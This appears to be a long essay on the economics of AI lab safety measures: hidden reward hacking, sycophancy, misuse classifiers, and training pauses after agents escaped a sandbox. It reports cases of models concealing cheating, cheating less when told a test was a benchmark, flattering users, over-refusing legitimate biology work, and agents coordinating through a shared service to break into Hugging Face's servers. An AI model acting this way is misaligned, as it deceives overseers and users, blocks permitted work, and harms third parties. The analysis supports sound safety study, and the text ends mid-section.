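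It had tested new environments for loopholes before using them, but the older models it tested with were not clever enough to find every loophole. Labs will probably have to repeat this work for each stronger model, as they do with computer security.

METR says developers have some incentive to reduce cheating, because it hurts users and therefore the developers' revenue. A business whose new software crashes because a model cheated can buy its next model from another lab. Jan Leike worried that easy switching would put labs that spend on safety at a disadvantage, but in this case it hurts labs that spend too little. In the profit model, reducing cheating therefore belongs in the zone where safety spending is profitable through its effect on output alone, at least for cheating that customers notice.

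### Cheating that customers can't see

Suppose a model cheats on ten jobs in a hundred and customers notice six of them. One training method halves all cheating, so customers notice three. Another leaves the cheating at ten jobs but makes it subtler, so customers notice only one. A lab that judges the methods by complaints would choose the second, even though it leaves twice as much cheating.

Customers already miss some cheating. Anthropic gave Claude models coding tasks where the solution was hidden in the files, for instance in a newer release of the same software. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The code may have worked, so the user would have had no reason to complain, but would have been misled about what the model could do alone.

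A newer model may be better at hiding its cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a LessWrong user called peralice reports testing Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a planted loophole. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was hard to spot because it described its solution with slightly different numbers from those in its code. Peralice at first believed the model and suspected a bug in the graders. The work took a couple of days and tested the line on only one task, so it is weak evidence about the model in general. Still, it shows why a low cheating rate in a test might not carry over to customers' use of the model.

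Training can cause this kind of concealment by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe Google's safety work on that model, which included looking at a training run where a penalty for shortcuts had mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. It was a small run and not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

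| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about cheating in the reasoning | −61% |
| Signs of cheating in the solutions | +26% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of cheating, there were 126 cases by the end for every 100 at the start. Cases the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who searched the model's reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had increased. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model went on mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so the penalty probably made the model mention it less often. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

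Employers can make the same mistake with injuries. If a factory pays a bonus for each month without a reported injury, workers have a reason to hide a sprained wrist. The recorded injury rate falls, and managers stop hearing about the machine that causes the sprains. Amazon's 2020 injury records may have had a milder version of this problem. Paul O'Neill guarded against it at Alcoa by penalising managers who failed to report injuries.

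METR similarly recommends that when a monitor catches a model cheating, the developer fix the loophole in the scoring program instead of penalizing the model. This takes more work than adding a penalty, but it creates no incentive for the model to hide what it is doing.

Labs also have their own reason to care about hidden cheating, because they use their models for research. But METR expects such cheating to interfere more with alignment research than with work on making models more capable. Researchers can easily time a program to see whether it runs faster, but they have no similarly simple test of whether a model is honest. METR considered the cheating it had seen by mid-2025 fairly harmless in itself. It worried more that rewarding a model for cheating in training could also reward it for scheming against its developers. Customers whose code works have no reason to pay for reducing that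 tail risk.

### The GPT-4o update

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count flattery, or sycophancy, as a form of cheating, because the model gets a good rating without being useful. When a model flatters, however, it misleads the same person who rates it.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and applauding people for stopping their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

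In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, since users, unlike hired contractors, often have a personal stake in hearing that their own business plan is good. OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

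The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a small trial with users, but a few expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release, and it decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers' impressions.

Public ridicule then led OpenAI to correct the mistake within days. The flattery was extreme enough for people to recognise from a screenshot, so the episode is only weak evidence that market pressure discourages flattery in general. Users in the trial had liked the same model, and a slightly less flattering version could have kept their approval without embarrassing OpenAI.

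### Do people prefer a flattering model?

Myra Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested milder flattery in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts where readers had agreed that the writer was at fault, and the models sided with the writer in about half of them.

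They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering or a more critical response. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model instructed to respond in one of those two ways. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering model were about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher and their willingness to use it again about 13% higher. Participants considered the two versions about equally objective, so they apparently didn't recognise the flattery.

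The experiments are good evidence that people prefer a flattering model after one conversation, but weaker evidence that they come back to it, because the researchers asked about future use and did not observe it. Someone who follows the model's advice and loses a friend might trust it less next time, or might blame the friend and keep trusting the model.

In the profit model, making an AI model less flattering could therefore reduce the value of its output to customers, while part of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. The friend who never gets an apology isn't a customer of the lab and may not know that an AI model was involved, so the lab's share of that harm, φ, is close to zero.

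Labs have reduced flattery anyway. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in its tests, and acknowledged that such reductions can make users less satisfied. It also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but restored it for paying customers within days because so many users objected. Some of them missed GPT-4o's style or had grown attached to it, so the protest isn't a measure of the demand for flattery. Still, it shows that a lab can lose goodwill by replacing a model that people find warm with one that scored as more honest in the lab's own tests.

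Business customers may be a better source of pressure, since a company that uses a model to check its contracts wants to hear about the mistakes. An audit by Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic than the company's previous models, but more willing than recent Claude models to state a falsehood it judged fairly harmless when instructed to in its system prompt. The business that builds a product on the model usually writes the system prompt, and the person who reads the falsehood may be that business's customer.

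## Filters against the misuse of AI models

A filter that stops an AI model from helping someone build a weapon mostly protects people who have never dealt with the lab. Customers get better code when a model stops cheating on programming tasks, but honest customers may notice this filter only when it blocks them by mistake. In the profit model, such a filter slightly lowers output, and nearly all of the harm it prevents would have fallen on third parties.

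### How the filters work

Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users find ways around the training. Several labs therefore add a classifier, a smaller AI system that scores each exchange for signs of misuse, such as help with a chemical weapon. If the score crosses a threshold, the system blocks the answer. A lower threshold catches more dangerous answers but also blocks more answers to harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal.

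Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules called a constitution. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly restricted chemicals. In the first version, from January 2025, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer as it appeared. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these two classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

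*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the filter increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, even after the researchers had switched to a smaller classifier. The filter also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly have been between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

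### Why the price fell

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how Anthropic made the filter cheaper in three steps:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if it flags something | 27.8 | 0.036% |
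| Probe first, larger classifier if it flags something | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Reading the request and answer together made the filter harder to bypass but increased the compute it needed by half. The third design cut compute by a factor of 5.4. A newer classifier and more efficient software account for a factor of three, so the two-stage arrangement contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

The last step replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already calculated while writing its answer. On one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per word or word fragment, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4, which fits the table, since 3.5% of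 23.7 is about 0.8.

When Cunningham and colleagues tested the older design alongside the new one, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%, while the computation required fell by more than 96%. That drop in refusals is much smaller than the one Anthropic advertises, from 0.38% to 0.05%.

The cheaper filter seems at least as hard to bypass as the older design. Hired testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the two were equally strong, testers would find about 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement could therefore be luck, but the cheaper filter is unlikely to be much weaker.

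Google found similar savings with filters against cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that combines a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checks only the cases where the probe is unsure. The combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and made slightly fewer errors, though the difference in errors was within the margin of uncertainty.

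Costs in practice may be higher than 1%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that classifiers make up close to 5% of the cost of running some models. His figure may cover older filters, or several at once.

Filters also take staff time, which is harder to price. The paper on the new design has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and testing took about 1,700 hours, most of a working year for one person. Anthropic also manually vets the users it exempts from its filters, pays rewards for reported weaknesses, and hires outside firms to watch forums and black markets for signs of new weaknesses. These costs don't shrink when the classifier gets cheaper, and they would burden a small lab more than a large one.

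### What a refusal rate means per million requests

A filter that blocks 0.05% of requests blocks 500 in every million. Suppose ten of the million are truly dangerous and the filter catches all of them. The other 490, or 98% of the blocked requests, are harmless. A filter can therefore be very accurate overall even though nearly all the blocks customers see are mistakes.

The average refusal rate also doesn't show which customers are blocked. If 10,000 of the million requests concern biology and all 500 refusals are among them, the refusal rate for biology is 5%. The filter would block a biologist who sends 40 requests a day about twice a day, while most other customers would never be blocked.

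Google's tests show how uneven the rates can be. Kramár and colleagues measured false alarms separately for ordinary coding requests and for harmless security questions, such as how a famous past breach happened:

| Filter | Harmless requests tested | False alarms | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's selected probe | Coding | 0.7% | 7,000 |
| Google's selected probe | Short security questions | 6.71% | 67,100 |
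| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Coding | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Short security questions | 14.09% | 140,900 |

These results come from research tests, so they don't show how often Gemini blocks its users. But the researchers chose some of this unevenness when they set the probe's threshold, giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests 25 times the weight of the rate on harmless security questions. That makes commercial sense, because most customers never ask about security, but it puts most of the burden on people who defend computer systems.

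### Blocked biologists and security researchers

Anthropic accepted far more over-refusal when it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The model could outperform experts on some complex biology tasks, and the company's tests suggested that it could give a would-be weapon maker abilities unavailable elsewhere. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic therefore launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. Fable 5 passed these requests to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback, instead of refusing them outright.

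Customers complained about the over-blocking. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules with help from experts and retraining the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The classifier now allows most questions about symptoms and lab results but still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

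Misuse is hard to filter because much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same work can heal or harm. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Being a scientist doesn't prove good intentions either, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (September 2026).

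The next release allows a rare direct measurement of how much filters reduce performance. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different filters, and that vetted users get Mythos, the more permissive version. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The stricter filters apparently lowered the score by about five points, though some of the gap could be chance. Fable 5.1 still beat the other models in Anthropic's comparison, so the company could accept the lower score more easily than a lab whose model was level with its rivals'.

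Security researchers have had the same trouble as biologists. The Decoder gives the example of someone who needs to reproduce a known flaw to fix it, which looks much like an attack. When OpenAI began sending some suspicious requests from its coding model to a different one, a developer objected in the company's forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* that even organisations that had verified their identity would be judged automatically.

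Both companies responded by narrowing their filters and vetting users. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic's security filters intervene about 60% less often per coding session, partly because the model may now look for software flaws, though it still may not write programs that exploit them. OpenAI released a model for approved defenders, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses far fewer requests. It also set up special access to its models for selected life-science institutions and acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers".

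Vetting shifts some of the burden to customers. For individual access, OpenAI requires a paid plan, an identity check, stricter account security and a physical security key. If a company doesn't label its traffic by user, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation's access after suspicious activity, so one employee's security test could stop everyone else's work.

### Why a lab might keep its filters, or drop them

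The benefit of a filter is easiest to see when a model's own training fails. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, tested OpenAI's newest model before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version without filters rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests, while every version with the full safeguards refused them all. After OpenAI corrected the model, the unfiltered version refused them too.

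Nobody can measure how many attacks the filters have prevented, but it is easy to calculate how much they must reduce the risk to justify their cost. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on running its models, 5% of it ($50 million) on filters, and a successful biological attack would do $1 trillion of damage. The filters are worth their cost to society if they lower the yearly chance of such an attack by at least one in 20,000. If the lab is worth $50 billion, it can lose at most that much, so the filters would have to lower the chance by at least one in 1,000 to justify their cost to the lab on financial grounds alone.

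Amodei says that Anthropic's filters cut into its profit margins, that some AI companies have no filters, and that nothing requires the others to keep theirs. He fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company saves money by removing its filters and everyone ends up in more danger.

The new designs make dropping filters less tempting, because removing one that adds 1% to computing costs saves a lab very little. The prospect of keeping customers could be a stronger temptation. If over-refusal drives away customers who bring in 3% of revenue, the lab loses more than it spends on running the filter. A rival without filters could attract those customers, and cheaper classifiers would not prevent this.

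However, the realistic alternative to a crude filter may be a later release rather than an unfiltered model. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months. If a lab would otherwise hold a model back, even a crude filter lets it earn revenue sooner.

### Spending heavily on the riskiest 1%

Expensive safeguards might drive away a lab's customers if the lab applied them to every task. But if only a few tasks could lead to catastrophe, the lab could reserve its most expensive safeguards for those tasks. These safeguards could include a slower, more thoroughly tested model or several independent checks of every step.

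Suppose an ordinary task costs one unit, and the lab gives 1% of tasks a treatment that costs ten times as much. The average cost is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09

so the safeguards add 9% overall. A treatment that costs 100 times as much on 0.1% of tasks adds about 10%. Even these figures may be too high for a competitive market, since Jan Leike thought that losing 10% of a model's performance might be prohibitive. But they are far below the 900% that a tenfold treatment would add if the lab applied it to every task.

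This calculation holds only if the lab can identify the right 1% of tasks. With Google's selected probe, false alarms on ordinary coding requests would raise the share of tasks that get the expensive treatment from 1% to about 1.6%, and the added cost from 9% to 14%. If the harmless tasks were all security questions, the probe would flag about 7.6% of tasks and the added cost would be 68%. In both cases the lab would still miss about one in twelve dangerous requests, the probe's miss rate for short requests. The probe missed about one in four conversations that became malicious over several turns.

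Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. Its probe flags 5.5% of traffic for further checks, and the system ends up refusing less than 1% of that. If the lab spent ten times the usual amount on everything the probe flagged, costs would rise by about 50%. If it did so only for the 0.05% of traffic that the system ends up refusing, they would rise by less than 0.5%. The argument is therefore strongest for filters with several stages, where cheap checks narrow down the traffic before the lab spends much on any of it. Later stages can correct false alarms, but they can't catch a dangerous request that the first stage missed.

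Even when the average cost is low, some customers can face a high one. A drug company whose work all falls in the risky 1% would pay the full tenfold price unless the lab spread the cost over all customers. In an extreme case, Anthropic restricted nearly all biology work when it launched Fable 5, because it could not yet separate the dangerous work from the rest.

Labs should find it easier to identify risky tasks in their own work than in users' requests. A company gives a few trusted people access to its bank account and makes everyone else send them requests, so it doesn't have to guess which employees might misuse the account. A lab could similarly allow only its most heavily checked AI agents to change the training of its next model. It would know in advance which tasks were critical because it had designed the process that way. It can't know in advance whether a stranger's question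 about a virus is dangerous, because that depends on what the stranger plans to do with the answer.

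## Pauses and release delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

A lab designs its own tests, so it can put its strictest controls on the most dangerous ones. OpenAI failed to do this in July 2026, when its models got out of an internal hacking test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, and in September it stopped training its most capable models again. Unlike a filter, which uses computing power and annoys some customers, a pause delays the lab's work.

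### How a test turned into a break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to training runs that began in May. The agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, were supposed to work separately and without internet access. But they could install software through a shared service called Artifactory, and on 12 May one of them left a note there asking the others for a missing file. Agents came to use the service to exchange messages, and by 26 May one had found a way to reach the internet through it.

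One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. The managers who handled an Artifactory outage in July didn't know about the message board, so they rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were online again and leaving each other messages in folder names.

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. They found 14 sets of Hugging Face login details exposed on the public internet, then used previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on dozens of the company's servers. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

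Most of the agents already had the right answer, which was easy to work out from code they had found online. They had also read that the grader checked how a model got its answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include the check, and the attack did not raise their scores.

OpenAI had tools that would probably have prevented the break-in. When it later gave the models the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had a good reason to leave some safeguards off, since the test was meant to measure what the models could do. But monitoring doesn't restrict what a model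 can do, so OpenAI could have used it without invalidating the test.

### Who paid for it

The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. The agents took some private data and many credentials from Hugging Face, and they took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the agents had hacked four services besides Hugging Face. None of these companies gained anything from the test.

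OpenAI was harmed in other ways. It quarantined the model, moved staff to security work and rebuilt much of its research system, at what OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls "great cost and delays to frontier research". Neither account gives a dollar figure for OpenAI's losses or anyone else's, so we can't calculate φ, the share of the harm that OpenAI bore. But before the break-in, OpenAI had put more safeguards on ChatGPT, where they protected its revenue, than on an internal test, where they mostly protected people outside the company.

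On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI as a "public nuisance" (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from practices he considers risky. He counts the Hugging Face hack as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026) and calls it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

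The demand for profits differs from ordinary damages, which depend on how much harm a company did. Under ordinary damages, a lab whose agents happened to stop at a few servers would owe little. If it had to hand over what it gained by cutting corners, it would have a reason to be careful even when it got lucky. But it is hard to say what profit OpenAI made from testing a model it never meant to sell. OpenAI's reply is also partly right about the economics, even if it doesn't work as a defence. A penalty on one lab raises that lab's costs and leaves its rivals' incentives mostly unchanged.

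### Two pauses in three months

These are the main restrictions OpenAI placed on its own research:

| When | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the incident | Research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models meant for release |
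| Still on hold on 26 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |

The two-week pause also happened because OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra, its next model, might have reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading lab had publicly slowed a model because of cyber risks.

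The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use had forced the company to stop taking new customers for its $200 subscription. OpenAI may have lost some sales in August, but customers evidently still wanted its products.

The September pause began with a smaller escape, in which an agent practising web searches on a stored copy of the web found a gap in the system that translates web addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The details come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's later safety document. Monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. In August, OpenAI had told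 staff to pause activity after a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was false. If that rule applied here, staff stopped the run well after the deadline.

OpenAI's safety argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. After that proved wrong, the company decided to "pause all other training" of its most capable models, according to the incident report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. In one case, agents found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education, though the data turned out to be public. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents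 probed US government sites* (2026).

### What 11 days cost

The period from 20 September to 1 October is 11 days, or 3% of a year. Adding the two weeks in the summer brings the total to 25 days, or nearly 7%.

Both figures are rough. Only the affected run is known to have stopped on 20 September, so other runs may have lost fewer than 11 days. But the largest planned run was on hold for more than two weeks, and some research had to wait for engineers to move it to more secure systems. The company could also use the time to work on security and alignment, and could perhaps use some of the idle chips to serve customers.

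The competitive harm from a pause also depends heavily on how long the lab's lead would last, so a year is the wrong period to measure it against. Suppose a lab's new model will be the best on the market for 90 days, until a rival releases a better one on a fixed date. An 11-day delay takes away 12% of that period. If the lead would have lasted only 30 days, the delay takes away 37%, and if it would have lasted ten, the rival releases its model first. Jan Leike's worry about losing 10% of a model's performance also applies to losing time.

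A lab loses less ground by pausing if its rivals pause too, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did, though they decided separately. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training in the summer after its models took unauthorised actions in security tests, and had restarted most of this work under new safeguards by 1 September. In one of the tests, an outside company had misconfigured the environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic then built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Fortune (2026) compared this system with OpenAI's new alerts.

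*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a post OpenAI published on 30 November, reports that the company said the pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI was arguing for rules that would also bind its rivals, so it had a reason to stress the harm, but it is probably right that there was some.

OpenAI might have avoided at least part of the two-week pause if it had spent a week in June extending its monitoring to its security tests. It already monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, and monitoring the tests too might have caught the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In that case, the extra safety work would have sped up the research. A lab can't count on this, because most precautions guard against accidents that would not have happened anyway. But the chance of avoiding a pause gives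 labs a selfish reason to contain their models, and that reason gets stronger as the pauses after escapes get longer.

### The controls that followed

When OpenAI restarted, it kept its training runs off the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the new system, and 日本時事新聞 describes it in detail. Each research model works inside a restricted environment within a virtual machine, and the cluster's network has no connection to the internet. Monitoring automatically stops a job if it detects that the model has got online. Staff can also halt any research job from a central control system, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of the order.

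The 35 seconds would not have helped much on 20 September if staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do. The automatic stop matters more because it doesn't require a decision from staff.

OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, says their findings included escapes from virtual machines and new routes to the internet. A model must also pass a safety review before staff can use it outside the sealed environment, and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says labs should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any such training run, though it calls the full standard used in aviation and nuclear power "aspirational".

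Monitoring may take more computing away from research than the September pause did. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, a lab could then do only 83% as much of that work (1 / 1.2). If the monitored work made up just 16% of the lab's research computing, monitoring would use as much computing over a year as an 11-day shutdown. Anthropic's customer filters add about 1%, but they judge whether a conversation is dangerous, while OpenAI's system follows everything an agent does and passes suspicious cases to increasingly powerful models to investigate.

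That 20% will probably fall, as the overhead from filters did. But a lab under pressure could cut it without anyone outside noticing, whereas the end of a public pause makes the news.

### Safety pledges with an eye on rivals

Well before 2026, labs had promised to pause development or release in some circumstances. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a feature these policies share. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, says the company will not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

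The same revision added a clause about competitors. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that if another lab releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the real-world danger had changed, then announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other lab.

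The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less once the same dangerous ability is available elsewhere. If anyone can get instructions for a biological weapon from a careless lab's model, blocking them in ChatGPT inconveniences honest biologists and protects few people. The argument is sound for a single lab whose model adds nothing new, but it becomes a problem when several labs reason this way. Suppose one careless release creates a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each further release with weaker safeguards adds 0.1 percentage points. Each of the next ten labs could call its own addition small, but together they would double the yearly risk to 2%.

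The clause also lets a lab's standards fall with those of its least careful competitor. If that competitor has no safeguards, a lab that promises only to have stronger ones has promised very little. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met that condition. In August 2026 the company tightened its requirements instead of relaxing them, so the clause has so far mattered less than its critics might have feared.

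Anthropic changed its policy more radically. Its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026, Time reported that a new version had dropped this unilateral promise. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of what other companies do from the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

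Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. The company also argued that if careful labs paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful labs would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Chris Painter of METR replied that without clear thresholds, danger could build up slowly without any single moment that set off an alarm.

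Kaplan's argument is strongest for a long pause, in which a lab could fall a generation behind. It is much weaker for a pause of a week or two, and Anthropic's conduct supports this, since it paused some training that summer without the old promise in force. Painter's objection is harder to answer. Both labs stopped after their models had attacked something, when there was an obvious fault to repair. The old policy was meant to stop a lab before anything went wrong, when the case for stopping is least obvious and a lab is most tempted to wait for a rival. The government would not have forced the labs to pause either. After OpenAI's September pause, President Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

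### Outside evaluators and doubts among staff

If a lab can rewrite its own promises, outsiders need a way to check what it is doing. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

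These arrangements could catch problems that customers never see, such as message boards on an internal server. A resident evaluator might also have asked in June why security tests ran without monitoring. However, METR is there because Anthropic invited it, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers. The safety citations that publicly traded coal companies must report also come from government inspectors, whom the owners cannot order to leave.

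On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The article says both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and were hard to contain in internal tests. Staff views don't measure risk, and unhappy employees may be the most likely to talk to a reporter. But these employees have seen the models, and they have little reason to exaggerate because their pay generally depends on the company doing well.

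Staff discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use only. The lab would give up sales but could still use the models for research, including research on the next model. This would protect the public from misuse by customers, but not from a model escaping. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was one that OpenAI never intended to release. Anthropic also told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

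### What stock-market investors might change

Anthropic's planned stock-market listing could put its managers under the same pressure for quarterly results that managers of listed coal mines face. This pressure would probably affect decisions about releases more than decisions about training.

Suppose a publicly traded lab expects to launch a model on 20 September that will add $30 million a day in revenue, and investors expect $10 billion in revenue for the quarter ending 30 September. If a safety review moves the launch to 1 October, the lab loses $330 million that quarter, about 3% of its expected revenue, and misses the forecast. A training pause of the same length would not reduce that quarter's revenue, because customers would keep paying for existing models. The pause would delay a launch months later, when few investors could trace the lost revenue back to it. Shareholders are therefore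 likely to put the most pressure on the final safety checks before a release.

A stock market listing could also make accidents more expensive for the lab. If the company were worth $500 billion, a 1% fall in its share price after a break-in would cost its owners $5 billion, far more than most fines. A listed company must tell investors about serious risks, and they can sue if it misleads them. These rules give a lab a reason to be honest about its safety record, at least about risks that could cause it losses.

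## The White House Accord and models of competition between AI labs

Most of the pauses and pledges of 2026 were decisions by individual labs. On 29 September, nine days into OpenAI's second pause, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia made a joint promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

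A joint promise is useful for safety measures that a lab would take only if its rivals did too. At the signing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said trust and innovation "are not in conflict". If that were always true, the labs would not need an accord, because each would adopt every worthwhile safety measure for its own benefit.

### What the six companies signed

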